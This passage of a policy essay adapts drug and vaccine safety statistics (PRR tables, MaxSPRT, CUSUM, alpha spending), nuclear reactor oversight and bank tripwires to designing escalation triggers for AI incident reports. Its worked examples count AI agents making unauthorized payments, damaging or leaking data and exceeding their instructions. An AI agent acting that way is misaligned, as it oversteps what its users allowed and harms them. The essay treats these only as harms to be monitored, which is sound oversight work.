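An AI regulator could build the same tables with systems in the rows and types of harm in the columns. The running example has 40 near-miss reports a year, which might come from three companies' agents:

| | Unauthorized payments | Damaged data | Leaked data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 10 | 7 | 20 |
| Agent B | 1 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Agent C | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
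| Total | 9 | 18 | 13 | 40 |

Agent C has the fewest reports, but unauthorized payments make up 5 of its 8 (62.5%), compared with 4 of 32 (12.5%) for the other two agents. The PRR is 5 and chi-squared is 9.2, so the pair passes the screening rule. Adding half a report to both the observed count of 5 and the expected count of 1 gives a shrunken ratio of 3.7, which is still high.

Chi-squared is unreliable with so few reports, but an exact calculation gives a 0.8% probability that 5 or more of the 9 payment reports would involve agent C by chance. Because the table contains nine pairs, at least one would show a result this unlikely by chance in roughly 7% of years. That is rare enough to justify an inquiry. A trigger based on the total, such as the threshold of 60 near-miss reports, would have given no warning, because the total was 40, exactly what the regulator expected.

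The inquiry should start with what customers use agent C for. If its maker sells it mainly for bookkeeping, it has more opportunities to make unauthorized payments, much as people on insulin are more likely to have strokes for reasons other than the drug. The regulator would then need to compare agent C with other agents doing the same work.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The EU guideline assumes that the comparison group contains many different products, most of which don't cause the reaction. The public website for the EU database covers 4,525 active substances. The AI market has a few very large companies, so masking would be much worse. Suppose a faulty update to agent A leads to 20 more reports of unauthorized payments. The comparison group for agent C then has 24 payment reports out of 52, and agent C's ratio drops from 5 to 1.4. Removing agent A, as Fusaroli and colleagues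 did with statins, leaves only agent B's 12 reports, just one of which concerns payments. If agents B and C also run on the same underlying model, they may share the fault, and comparing them would not reveal it.

Frequent updates make the numbers even smaller. If agent C gets a new model every month, its 8 reports are spread across 12 versions, and hardly any version will reach 3 cases. Combining the versions gives enough reports to analyze but can hide a fault that lasted only a month. Drug regulators face this problem when a factory produces a bad batch, and the EU guideline suggests watching for sudden changes in the number of reports about a product. It also warns that few studies have tested such methods. If incident reports include the model version, an AI regulator can group them by model family and check whether they cluster after a particular update.

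The method also requires everyone to describe harms the same way. Drug regulators use a shared medical dictionary called MedDRA, and screening works well at its second most detailed level. AI companies have not agreed on an equivalent. If agent A's maker files its 3 payment incidents as "user error", agent C's ratio rises from 5 to 20. If agent C's maker divides its 5 payment incidents into wrong amounts, wrong recipients and unapproved purchases, it may have fewer than 3 of each, and the screening may miss them. The regulator could prevent both problems by classifying the incidents itself from the companies' descriptions, which is feasible with 40 reports a year.

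Companies could manipulate the ratio even if every report were classified correctly. If agent C's maker filed another 32 reports of trivial data errors, payments would make up 5 of its 40 reports, the same 12.5% as for the other agents, and its ratio would fall to 1. A company would look safer by reporting more minor harm, so the regulator should screen serious and minor events separately.

A rise that affects all systems equally would leave every ratio unchanged, as with any comparison of companies' shares of reports. This is the most serious limitation for an escalation trigger, because a general rise is the strongest reason to tighten the rules for the whole industry.

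Comparing years instead of systems solves part of this problem. Suppose unauthorized payments double for all three agents, from 9 to 18, while other near misses stay at 31. Their share of reports rises from 22.5% to 36.7%, a ratio of 1.6. General growth in use or reporting would affect the other harms too, so the comparison partly corrects for it without usage data. But with so few reports, chi-squared is only 2.1, so even a doubling would fail the screening rule. If all types of harm rise by the same proportion, the shares don't change, and the regulator would need exposure data and audits of reporting to detect the increase.

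### What an AI regulator can adopt

The tables are most useful for choosing which systems and types of harm to investigate, especially while companies don't have to disclose usage. If an inquiry traces agent C's payment problem to a weakness that other agents share, the regulator should consider a rule for all of them, even if the other agents' ratios look normal. Otherwise, it can deal with agent C's maker alone.

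The European procedure transfers better than the statistics because it doesn't depend on having thousands of products. An AI law could require the regulator to validate each signal by a deadline, record why it closed or pursued the signal, and demand data from the company during the assessment. The law could also list events that always lead to an inquiry, regardless of the statistics.

The deadlines for AI would have to be shorter, though. In Europe, confirmation, the company's response and the committee's assessment can take about five months, not counting the time needed to detect and validate the signal. A drug usually doesn't change in that time, but an AI company may have replaced its model several times. The regulator should therefore be able to finish assessing a model after the company retires it, and to require evidence that its successor doesn't have the same fault.

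## Testing repeatedly as reports arrive

Once a regulator knows which harm to watch, such as unauthorized payments by AI agents, it won't want to wait until the end of the year to count the reports. But each additional look at the data raises the overall chance of a false alarm.

### How false alarms accumulate

In the textbook case, researchers compare two equally good treatments and test all the data so far at the 5% level after each new batch of patients. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the chance that at least one test finds a difference that isn't there, and the stricter level that would keep the overall chance at 5%:

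| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm at 5% per test | Level per test that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain eventually. The chance grows fairly slowly because each test reuses the data from earlier tests. It grows faster if a regulator tests each quarter separately, because those tests share no data. The running example averages 40 near-miss reports a year, or 10 a quarter. At that rate, 16 or more reports arrive by chance in 4.9% of quarters, so a trigger set at 16 would give at least one false alarm in 18% of years and in 63% of five-year periods.

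### Spending an error allowance

The stricter levels in the table work only if the regulator fixes the number of tests in advance. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) describes a more flexible method, which spreads the 5% over time. The researchers decide beforehand how much of the 5% they may have used by the time a given share of the data has arrived. At each test, they can use the amount that has become available since the previous one.

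A regulator can use up the allowance at different speeds. With five tests, one common plan requires a difference of 2.41 standard deviations every time. Another requires about 4.56 at the first test and 2.04 at the last, so it keeps nearly all of the allowance for the end. The second plan suits a trigger with burdensome consequences, because only overwhelming evidence would set off the trigger early. If AI use is growing quickly and a missed rise would do a lot of damage, the regulator should use more of the allowance early.

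The flexible method grew out of a trial of the heart drug propranolol in 3,837 patients. The trial's monitoring board had planned seven looks at the data and stopped at the sixth, almost a year early, when the difference in deaths reached 2.82 standard deviations against a limit of 2.23. Critics pointed out that the board scheduled its meetings around its members' calendars, while the statistics assumed equal amounts of new data between looks. A spending plan doesn't need equal intervals or a fixed number of looks. Someone could abuse this flexibility by scheduling extra tests whenever the result was close to the limit. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that a determined effort to do so could double the false-alarm rate, but that it gains little under the most commonly used plans.

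An AI law would also have to state how long the false-alarm allowance lasts. A regulator that resets a 5% allowance every January has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in five years.

### RotaShield and the Vaccine Safety Datalink

Vaccine safety researchers developed their own form of repeated testing after RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, was linked to bowel obstruction and withdrawn in 1999. More than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose by then. According to Davis, later studies found that the risk of obstruction was more than 20 times the normal level between 3 and 14 days after vaccination.

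Voluntary reports had revealed the problem, but they couldn't show how many cases to expect without the vaccine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, whose records link each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses, could provide that number. The CDC had set it up in 1990 with four health insurers that also provide care, and it grew to include ten, with more than nine million members at a time. Researchers had used it for slow, elaborate studies, but after RotaShield and Vioxx they adapted it to produce a few simple counts every week. Routine weekly monitoring began in 2005.

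Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, applied weekly tests to past RotaShield data and found that they would have raised the alarm in May 1999, after 16 weeks of monitoring. Voluntary reports began to attract attention at about the same time, so weekly testing would have been no faster. But it would have given officials a measured excess over the normal rate instead of a set of reports that might be coincidences.

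In another replay, the new whooping cough vaccine at first seemed to cause more seizures than the old one, although earlier trials had found the opposite. The insurers had probably become better at recording seizures over the years, which made the newer vaccine look worse. Once the researchers adjusted for that trend, they found that the new vaccine was safer.

### The test that depended on the question

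The Datalink team began with the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and factories use to monitor quality. It compares two explanations of the data: the risk is normal, or it is r times the normal level, where the user chooses r. In the version for rare events that Suling and Pigeot describe, the score after c cases, when μ were expected, is

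$$LLR = c \ln r - (r-1)\mu$$

The score is the log likelihood ratio (LLR). It rises with each case that occurs and falls as the number of expected cases grows. If the test is set to have a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real increase, a score of about 2.77 or higher signals an increase, and a score of about −1.56 or lower indicates that the risk is normal. Monitoring continues while the score is between those limits.

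The team applied the test to a new childhood vaccine with two values of r. The test signalled when set to detect a doubling of risk, but indicated no increase when set to detect a 20% rise. Investigators could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the vaccine, depending on a value of r they had chosen with little evidence.

Two cases from the running example show how much the choice matters. The regulator expects 4 serious-incident reports a year, which means 2 by the end of June and 20 in five years.

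| Reports received | Reports expected | Score for a doubling (r = 2) | Score for a 20% rise (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2.85 (signal) | 0.88 (undecided) |
| 24 | 20 | −3.36 (normal risk) | 0.38 (undecided) |

The first row resembles what the team saw. Reports are arriving at 3.5 times the expected rate, but each report adds only 0.18 to the score in the test for a 20% rise, compared with 0.69 in the test for a doubling. Davis explains the problem using a case like the second row, where the true risk is 20% above normal. In that case, a test for a doubling returns a result of normal risk, because the data fit normal risk better than they fit a doubling.

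The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved the problem by letting the data choose r. His maximized SPRT, or MaxSPRT, asks only whether the risk is above normal, and uses the value of r that fits best, which is c/μ. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give the resulting score for rare events:

$$LLR = (\mu - c) + c \ln\frac{c}{\mu}$$

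If c is no greater than μ, the score is zero. The user chooses the false-alarm allowance and the length of monitoring, measured in expected cases. These determine the critical value at which the test signals. A longer period needs a higher critical value because there are more opportunities for a false alarm. Leite (2018) reviewed 31 systems for monitoring vaccines in near real time and found that this version of MaxSPRT was the most common test.

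### MaxSPRT in the running example

For one year with 4 expected reports and a 5% allowance, the critical value is 3.245. Seven reports by the end of June give a score of (2 − 7) + 7 ln(7/2) = 3.77, so the test signals. Six reports give 2.59, which is too low. Six would have been enough in a single test at the end of June, because six or more reports arrive by chance only 1.7% of the time. Repeated testing requires more reports by that date because it allows a check after every report.

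The basic method has an odd feature. One report on 1 January would be enough for a signal, because almost none were expected by then. Kulldorff and Silva therefore recommend requiring at least three or four cases. This saves the part of the allowance that would have gone on very early signals, so the critical value can be lower. With a minimum of three, it falls to 2.70, and the test signals if reports arrive at least this quickly:

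| Reports since 1 January | Signal if the last one arrives within |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 months |
| 4 | 2.9 months |
| 5 | 4.3 months |
| 6 | 5.8 months |
| 7 | 7.5 months |
| 8 | 9.3 months |
| 9 | 11.1 months |
| 10 | 12 months |

The regulator can also spread the 5% over a longer period. These results are from Kulldorff and Silva, converted to 4 expected reports a year. The test again requires at least three reports to signal. The average times include only cases where the test signals.

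| Length of monitoring | Chance of detecting a doubling | Average time to signal | Chance of detecting a tripling | Average time to signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months | 51% | 6.5 months | 91% | 5 months |
| 30 months | 73% | 12 months | 99% | 7 months |
| 5 years | 94% | 20 months | Nearly 100% | 8 months |

A single test after five years would detect a doubling about 97% of the time, but the result would come more than three years later than with repeated testing. Getting the result that much sooner is worth a detection rate three percentage points lower. Even so, 20 months is a long wait when companies replace their models every few months, and no sequential test can fix the shortage of reports.

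### One alarm and one reassurance

Weekly monitoring led the United States to change its policy on a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Researchers already knew that measles vaccines could cause seizures, almost always from fever. But Davis reports that children who received the combined vaccine had 1.98 times the seizure risk of those who received the chickenpox vaccine separately (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73). The excess peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Further analyses confirmed the finding, and the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in children under four, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

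The reassuring case involved a meningitis vaccine for adolescents, introduced in 2005. By that summer, the national reporting system had received 4 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary form of paralysis, in vaccinated people. The Datalink found no excess of cases, and Davis credits this result with helping vaccination to continue.

The evidence was weaker than that suggests. Lieu and colleagues report that after 106 weeks there had been no cases in about 120,000 doses, but only 0.18 were expected. By the rule of three, the risk could still have been up to about 17 times normal. The lack of a signal made a RotaShield-sized danger unlikely but couldn't rule out a fivefold increase. A regulator that reports "no signal" should always publish the expected number of cases too.

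The same study shows why a few early cases shouldn't cause panic. By week 14, three vaccinated adolescents had developed facial paralysis, compared with none in a matched unvaccinated group. Two more cases among the vaccinated would have produced a signal. But the next case was in the unvaccinated group, and by week 44 each group had four.

### Correcting for bias

MaxSPRT controls false alarms due to chance, but it can't correct an unfair comparison, such as the one in the whooping cough replay. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of error with negative controls. These are outcomes that the vaccine can't plausibly cause, so any signal had to be false. They chose 93 such outcomes for the 2009 swine flu vaccine, including bruised toes and hepatitis C, and tested each one monthly for nine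 months.

| Adjustment | False alarms, compared with earlier years | False alarms, compared with the same people at other times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Calibration only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Calibration uses the errors on the negative controls to estimate how far results are typically off. For a single test, suppose the estimated log relative risk is β, with standard error s, and the errors on the negative controls have an average of b and a standard deviation of σ. The calibrated test statistic is

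$$z = \frac{\beta - b}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

Suppose incidents appear to have doubled, so β is 0.69, and s is 0.35. Without calibration, z is 1.98 and the one-sided p-value is 2.4%. With calibration, if b and σ are both 0.2, z falls to 1.22 and the p-value rises to 11%. For repeated testing, Schuemie and colleagues similarly raise MaxSPRT's critical value.

In the comparison with earlier years, bias caused more false alarms than repeated testing did. This result matters for AI regulators, who will usually have to make the same kind of comparison. A regulator could ask companies to use the incident reporting system to also report events that an agent's behavior can't affect, such as power failures at data centers. If reports of several such events rose together, the likely explanation would be better reporting. The method assumes that the bias in these controls resembles the bias in the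 outcome of interest, an assumption that is harder to defend for AI incidents than for diagnoses in one set of medical records. Calibration can also hide real increases, because it demands stronger evidence.

### When the data change after the test

Sequential tests normally assume that old data stay the same as new data arrive. But doctors revise diagnoses, and regulators discover duplicate reports. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) shows how badly a single correction can distort the results when the sample is small.

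In their example, researchers compare the first 28 days after vaccination with the following 56 days. If the vaccine is harmless, each illness has a one in three chance of falling in the first period. The researchers plan two tests and allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on the first. Four people fall ill, all in the first period. The chance of that is (1/3)⁴, or 1.23%, so they announce a signal. Then they learn that one of the four fell ill in the second period. The chance of three or more of the four falling ill in the first period is 11.1%, more than twice the chance of a false alarm allowed for the whole study.

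Silva and Maro propose deciding beforehand how many mistaken cases the test should tolerate and raising the threshold to match. In their simulations for rare events, one mistaken case raised the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 8.5%, and three raised it to 17%. Tolerating the right number brought the rate back to about 5%, but each additional mistaken case tolerated delayed a signal by about two cases. If the harm rate in the running example had doubled to 8 reports a year, two cases would take three months to arrive.

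An AI regulator needs this protection because a single report can decide whether the trigger fires. With 7 reports by the end of June, the score reaches the critical value of 3.245 and the trigger fires. If the seventh report turns out to be a user's mistake, the score drops to 2.59 and the trigger should not have fired. Late reports are less of a problem because they can't cause a false alarm, though they can delay a true one.

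A Korean study adjusted for late data by reducing the expected number of cases to match the share of medical claims likely to have arrived. In *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea*, Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran monthly MaxSPRT tests on the records of more than 43 million vaccinated people. They found signals for severe allergic reactions in April 2021 and for myocarditis in September 2021, both before Korean regulators acted. They found none for heart attacks or for a bowel condition they used as a negative control. But they ran the tests years later and chose the outcomes knowing which ones the vaccines caused.

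### Detecting a change that comes later

MaxSPRT suits a new vaccine, whose risk is probably the same from the first dose onward. The harm rate of AI agents can change suddenly with a software update, and a long safe record then makes an increase harder to detect. Suppose the regulator receives the expected 12 reports over three years, and then the harm rate doubles and 8 arrive in the fourth year. The test compares 20 reports with 16 expected and gives a score of only 0.46.

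A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by preventing long quiet periods from offsetting later reports. E. S. Page, a Cambridge statistician, introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. In the running example, with 1 expected report a quarter, the regulator could add each quarter's reports to a running score, subtract 1.5, and reset the score to zero whenever it would become negative. The chart signals when the score reaches 3.5.

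| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 (signal) |

MaxSPRT would give the same seven quarters a score of 1.47, far short of a signal. With these settings, the chart takes about 20 months on average to detect a doubling, however long the quiet period before it. Its weakness is that it doesn't limit the overall chance of a false alarm. Even if nothing changes, it gives a false alarm about once every 20 years on average, so a regulator running such charts for 20 types of harm should expect about one a year.

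Other tests remain valid however long monitoring lasts and whenever the regulator decides to stop. The tests that Dai and colleagues applied to reports of myocarditis are of this kind. One simple version works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The regulator starts with an imaginary stake of 1, which grows or shrinks with the evidence for a doubling:

$$\text{stake} = 2^c e^{-\mu}$$

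If nothing has changed, the average stake stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Seven reports by the end of June would bring the stake to 17.3, and an eighth would bring it to 34.6. As in Wald's test, the result depends on the increase the regulator chooses to test for, but here the regulator can split the stake among bets on several increases. The regulator never has to set an end date, although a long safe record delays detection here too.

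A CUSUM chart seems the best choice for a trigger that covers the whole industry for years, because nobody knows when a harmful change might come. MaxSPRT is better for watching one new model in the months after its release.

### What AI monitoring lacks

All these calculations require an expected number of incidents. Vaccine researchers can calculate it from the number of doses and the usual rate of the illness, as they did for the six blood clots. The Datalink also covers a defined group of people, so a child's vaccination at a clinic and later seizure appear in the same records, even if a hospital elsewhere treats the seizure.

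An AI regulator may have neither figure. If use doubled without the regulator knowing, a five-year MaxSPRT would raise a false alarm about harm per hour 94% of the time, the same rate at which it would detect a real doubling. A wrong baseline can also cause false alarms. If the regulator assumes 4 reports a year when the true average has always been 6, its chance of a false alarm is 22% over 15 months and 49% over five years, instead of 5%, by Kulldorff and Silva's figures. Silva and Maro recommend a version of MaxSPRT that allows for an uncertain baseline unless the historical group is at least five times as large as the group under surveillance. That version would prevent many of these false alarms but need more evidence to signal.

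Of the missing data, the link between use and harm is the hardest to supply. An AI company has a record of what its chatbot told a patient, while a hospital has the record of what happened to the patient afterward. Combining the two would expose very private information. The Datalink offers a partial model, because each insurer keeps its own detailed records. A coordinating center sends every insurer the same program and receives only the data it needs. For weekly monitoring, those are counts by age and sex. AI companies could run a regulator's program on their logs in the same way, at least for harms that appear in the logs.

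AI companies have one advantage over vaccine researchers, because they can give a new model to a random half of their customers while the rest keep the old one. If both groups use the agents equally and the models are equally safe, each incident is equally likely to involve either model, so the regulator needs no historical baseline. Publicity would affect reporting in both groups alike. With the limits Lieu and colleagues used for facial paralysis, five incidents with the new model and none with the old would produce a signal. Such a comparison could catch a dangerous update within weeks if incidents were frequent enough, but it would miss any danger the two models share.

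## Steps of stricter rules and who decides on them

A regulator will often have to act before it is sure that AI agents have become more dangerous, whichever test it uses. Weak evidence is enough for reversible steps that impose little burden, such as demanding data or inspecting a company, but requiring approval before release or suspending a product needs much stronger evidence.

Suppose a data demand costs the industry $2 million and a suspension costs it $2 billion. In the running example, the regulator expects 4 serious-incident reports a year. If the harm rate hasn't changed, at least 6 reports will still arrive by chance in 21% of years, so a data demand triggered by 6 reports would waste about $430,000 a year on average. A suspension triggered by 8 reports would be a false alarm in only 5% of years, but would waste about $100 million a year on average. The data demand would also catch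 a doubling of the harm rate 81% of the time, compared with 55% for the suspension.

### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known account of graduated response in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its base, followed by warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, and finally suspension and then revocation of a firm's license. The regulator starts at the bottom, moves up if the firm refuses to cooperate, and moves back down when the firm cooperates. The pyramid narrows toward the top because regulators should rarely need the harshest steps. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when a firm knows how far the regulator could go.

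A separate pyramid applies to whole industries. It starts with self-regulation, continues with rules that companies write and the government enforces, and ends with government rules that carry mandatory penalties. An escalation trigger moves an industry up this pyramid.

A company has much less control over whether its whole industry faces stricter rules than over whether it is punished itself. It can avoid a fine by improving, but if ten companies each cause a tenth of the incidents and one of them halves its incidents, the total falls by only 5%. Stricter rules for everyone also burden companies that have done nothing wrong, so the regulator should first check whether it can solve the problem at one company, as California tried when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving.

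The pyramid also needs some adjustment for AI, because a company can cooperate fully and still sell a dangerous model. The regulator has to respond to evidence of danger as well as to bad behavior, and must be able to skip steps in an emergency.

### How American nuclear plants move up and down

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has set out such steps in unusual detail in its Reactor Oversight Process, which has applied to individual plants since April 2000. Ratings under the previous system had often led to little action. According to Lochbaum's *Reactor Oversight Process* (2016), the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of that system's last ten years on a watch list.

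The NRC uses inspectors' findings together with performance indicators that plant operators submit every quarter. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists the indicators, including the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation. Each finding or indicator is green, white, yellow or red, in order of increasing concern.

The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the agency chose the thresholds. To set the line between green and white, staff looked at each plant's worst recorded value and picked a round number that about 95% of plants had stayed within. For the higher thresholds, they used computer models of reactor accidents where they could. An indicator turns yellow at the level that would raise the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000, and red at the level that would raise it by 1 in 10,000. Where the models could not produce a threshold,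 staff relied on existing legal limits or their own judgment, and some indicators have no yellow or red level.

An AI regulator could copy the 95% method once it had a few years of comparable data. But that method only identifies companies that do worse than their peers, so if the whole industry were unsafe, most companies would still be rated green. The accident models avoid this problem, but they depend on knowing how small failures combine into a disaster, which is much harder to work out for AI agents than for pumps and valves.

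The colors determine which of five columns a plant belongs in. This table follows the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

| Column | What puts a plant there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensee response | Only green results, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2. Regulatory response | Any other white results | The operator analyzes the causes, and the NRC inspects its work |
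| 3. Degraded performance | One yellow result | A broader inspection, an independent check of how far the problem extends, and usually a public meeting |
| 4. Multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone | Several yellow results or one red | An in-depth inspection, an outside review of the plant's safety culture, a meeting with the commissioners, and possibly an order to shut down |
| 5. Unacceptable performance | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | A shutdown order |

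The rules are nearly mechanical for the first four columns, but the fifth requires judgment. Some false alarms are acceptable at the early steps. In 2016, a fourth unplanned shutdown turned an indicator white at a reactor in New Jersey. That can easily happen by chance, but it leads only to an additional inspection. Five of the country's 95 reactors were in column 2 for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

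A plant can't return to a lower column just because its numbers improve. If an indicator turns white in the spring and green again in the summer, the plant stays in column 2 until it passes the inspection that the white result triggered. To leave column 4, the operator must complete a written list of improvements, and the NRC can keep some of the extra oversight for up to two years afterward.

The NRC made the ladder more lenient in May 2026. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2021), three white results in one broad area, such as reactor safety, put a plant in column 3. Under the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026), no number of white results puts a plant in column 3. This seems unwise, because several minor failures at one plant can point to bad management that no single failure reveals. The agency also stopped counting white findings that operators identify themselves,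 to encourage operators to look for problems. An AI regulator could borrow that idea to weaken companies' incentive to hide incidents, provided it still checks that they fix what they find.

The commissioners also gave up some of their control over future changes. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that staff can now revise the process without a vote, unless a majority of commissioners objects, and may announce revisions in notes that are not always public. The same round of reforms cut resources for safety inspections by about 38%. An AI law should specify who can change the steps and require them to publish every change. Otherwise, officials could weaken the steps without most people noticing.

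### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through the six-inch steel, leaving only a thin lining not designed to hold the pressure. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

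Davis-Besse had received only green ratings under the new process. According to *Rapid Regulator Response* (Lochbaum, 2016), the NRC announced in April 2002 that the plant was one of the country's top performers. On the same day, the agency reported that the corrosion had reduced safety margins more than any event since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the warning signs that inspectors missed. The plant had never lost more than about 0.06 gallons of cooling water a minute through unidentified leaks, but after a repair in 1999 it was losing 0.15 to 0.25 gallons. The NRC did not pursue the increase because the legal limit was 1 gallon. Workers also had to clean acid out of the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed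 cleaning before.

The good ratings made these signs easier to miss. The NRC paid less attention to plants it considered good performers, and under the new process inspectors had to leave minor issues out of their reports. The agency also had reason to doubt how reliable a green rating was for this plant. Before adopting the indicators, it had tried them on 17 reactors and found that they distinguished the best from the worst but were less effective for average ones, a group that included Davis-Besse.

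Discretion also failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. After cracks turned up at another plant, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or justify waiting. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until a refueling shutdown at the end of the following March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but then compromised and let the plant run until mid-February. The staff had no guidance written for such a decision, and the agency took more than a year to explain its decision. GAO's consultants found that the staff had underestimated the risk, and even the staff's estimate was higher than the risk the agency generally accepted.

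*Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* reports that a task force found the damage preventable and partly blamed the NRC for failing to put together information it already had. The agency then required more thorough examinations of reactor vessels at other plants, so one near miss led to stricter rules for many plants without any rise in the number of incidents. An AI regulator should compare each company with its own past record as well as with a fixed limit, and inspect some companies at random even if their figures look excellent.

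### Automatic triggers for banks

American banking law relies more heavily on automatic triggers, because Congress had lost patience with regulators' discretion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards and found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the cases. GAO said the regulators had a wide choice of enforcement actions but preferred to work with banks informally. It called for a "tripwire system".

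Later that year, Congress created prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to assign each bank to one of five categories according to its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Regulators must take increasingly severe action as a bank's capital shrinks.

The system had its first serious test in the financial crisis that began in 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 bank failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. From 2008, every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for lack of capital caused the fund a loss. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were similar to those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

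The triggers took effect late because capital is a lagging indicator. Loans go bad and earnings fall first, and capital drops only when the bank has to absorb the losses. By then, it may be too late to save the bank. A count of serious AI incidents could lag in the same way. Near misses, failed security tests and agents exceeding their instructions might reveal trouble sooner, much as GAO found that a bank's loan quality and access to cash helped predict failure.

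Regulators could have acted before the triggers were met. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. Yet in many cases, regulators took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days before the automatic process began or the bank failed. The crisis is therefore evidence against relying on discretion as well as against a badly chosen trigger.

These figures may understate the triggers' benefits, though, because a bank that raised more capital to avoid crossing a threshold would not appear among the failures. Regulators told GAO that the system encouraged banks to do this. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the triggers properly, and attributed the disappointing results to the system's reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn. GAO recommended considering additional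 triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed agreed that the system needed changes.

### Automatic, discretionary, or act-or-explain

A law can handle a crossed threshold in three ways. Under an automatic rule, the stricter requirement takes effect without any further decision. Under a discretionary rule, officials weigh the evidence and decide whether to impose the requirement. Under an act-or-explain rule, they must either impose it by a deadline or publish their reasons for not doing so.

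The main argument for automatic rules is that they work even when officials are timid, distracted or too close to the industry. Companies also know in advance what will happen. But an automatic rule is based only on its indicator, whatever other evidence exists, and companies can manipulate the indicator, for instance by hiding the report that would bring the count to the threshold. They can also challenge individual reports in court. If the threshold is 8 reports and a judge decides that one of the 8 was a user's mistake, the stricter requirement loses its legal basis.

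Officials with discretion can use evidence that a count of incidents would miss, such as the low platelets that made the six blood clots alarming. But they can also use that discretion to delay or overreact. American courts can overturn an agency's decision if it lacks a reasoned explanation, which gives companies another chance to postpone stricter rules. A law that specifies the condition and the consequence leaves less to argue about.

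Discretion is even less predictable when a legislature decides. After the summer's AI incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, American senators seemed close to acting in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described negotiations over a bill that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that two senators, one from each party, were pressing for a vote on their own bill. A coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited the incidents as grounds for mandatory standards and independent audits. The evidence about AI hardly changed over the next two weeks, yet by the end of them the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported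 that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election.

Companies can influence even automatic rules, because somebody has to write them. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than a rival bill and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company that helped write a trigger could similarly ask for a threshold that its products would never reach.

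The NRC's procedure for departing from its ladder is close to act-or-explain. If the prescribed response seems wrong for a plant, the regional office must write a memo describing the plant's problems, the prescribed response, its proposed alternative and its reasons. The agency's top staff official must approve the memo, and the NRC then publishes it. The departure can make the response stronger or weaker, but it can't change the plant's column, so the public can still see how the plant scored. Staff must also consider whether the case reveals a flaw in the rules.

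An act-or-explain rule lets a regulator use a lower threshold, because the regulator can cancel some of the false alarms. For example, a careful review might cancel 80% of false alarms and 10% of real ones, while a captured regulator might cancel 95% of false alarms and 60% of real ones.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of acting on a doubled harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic at 8 reports | 5% | 55% |
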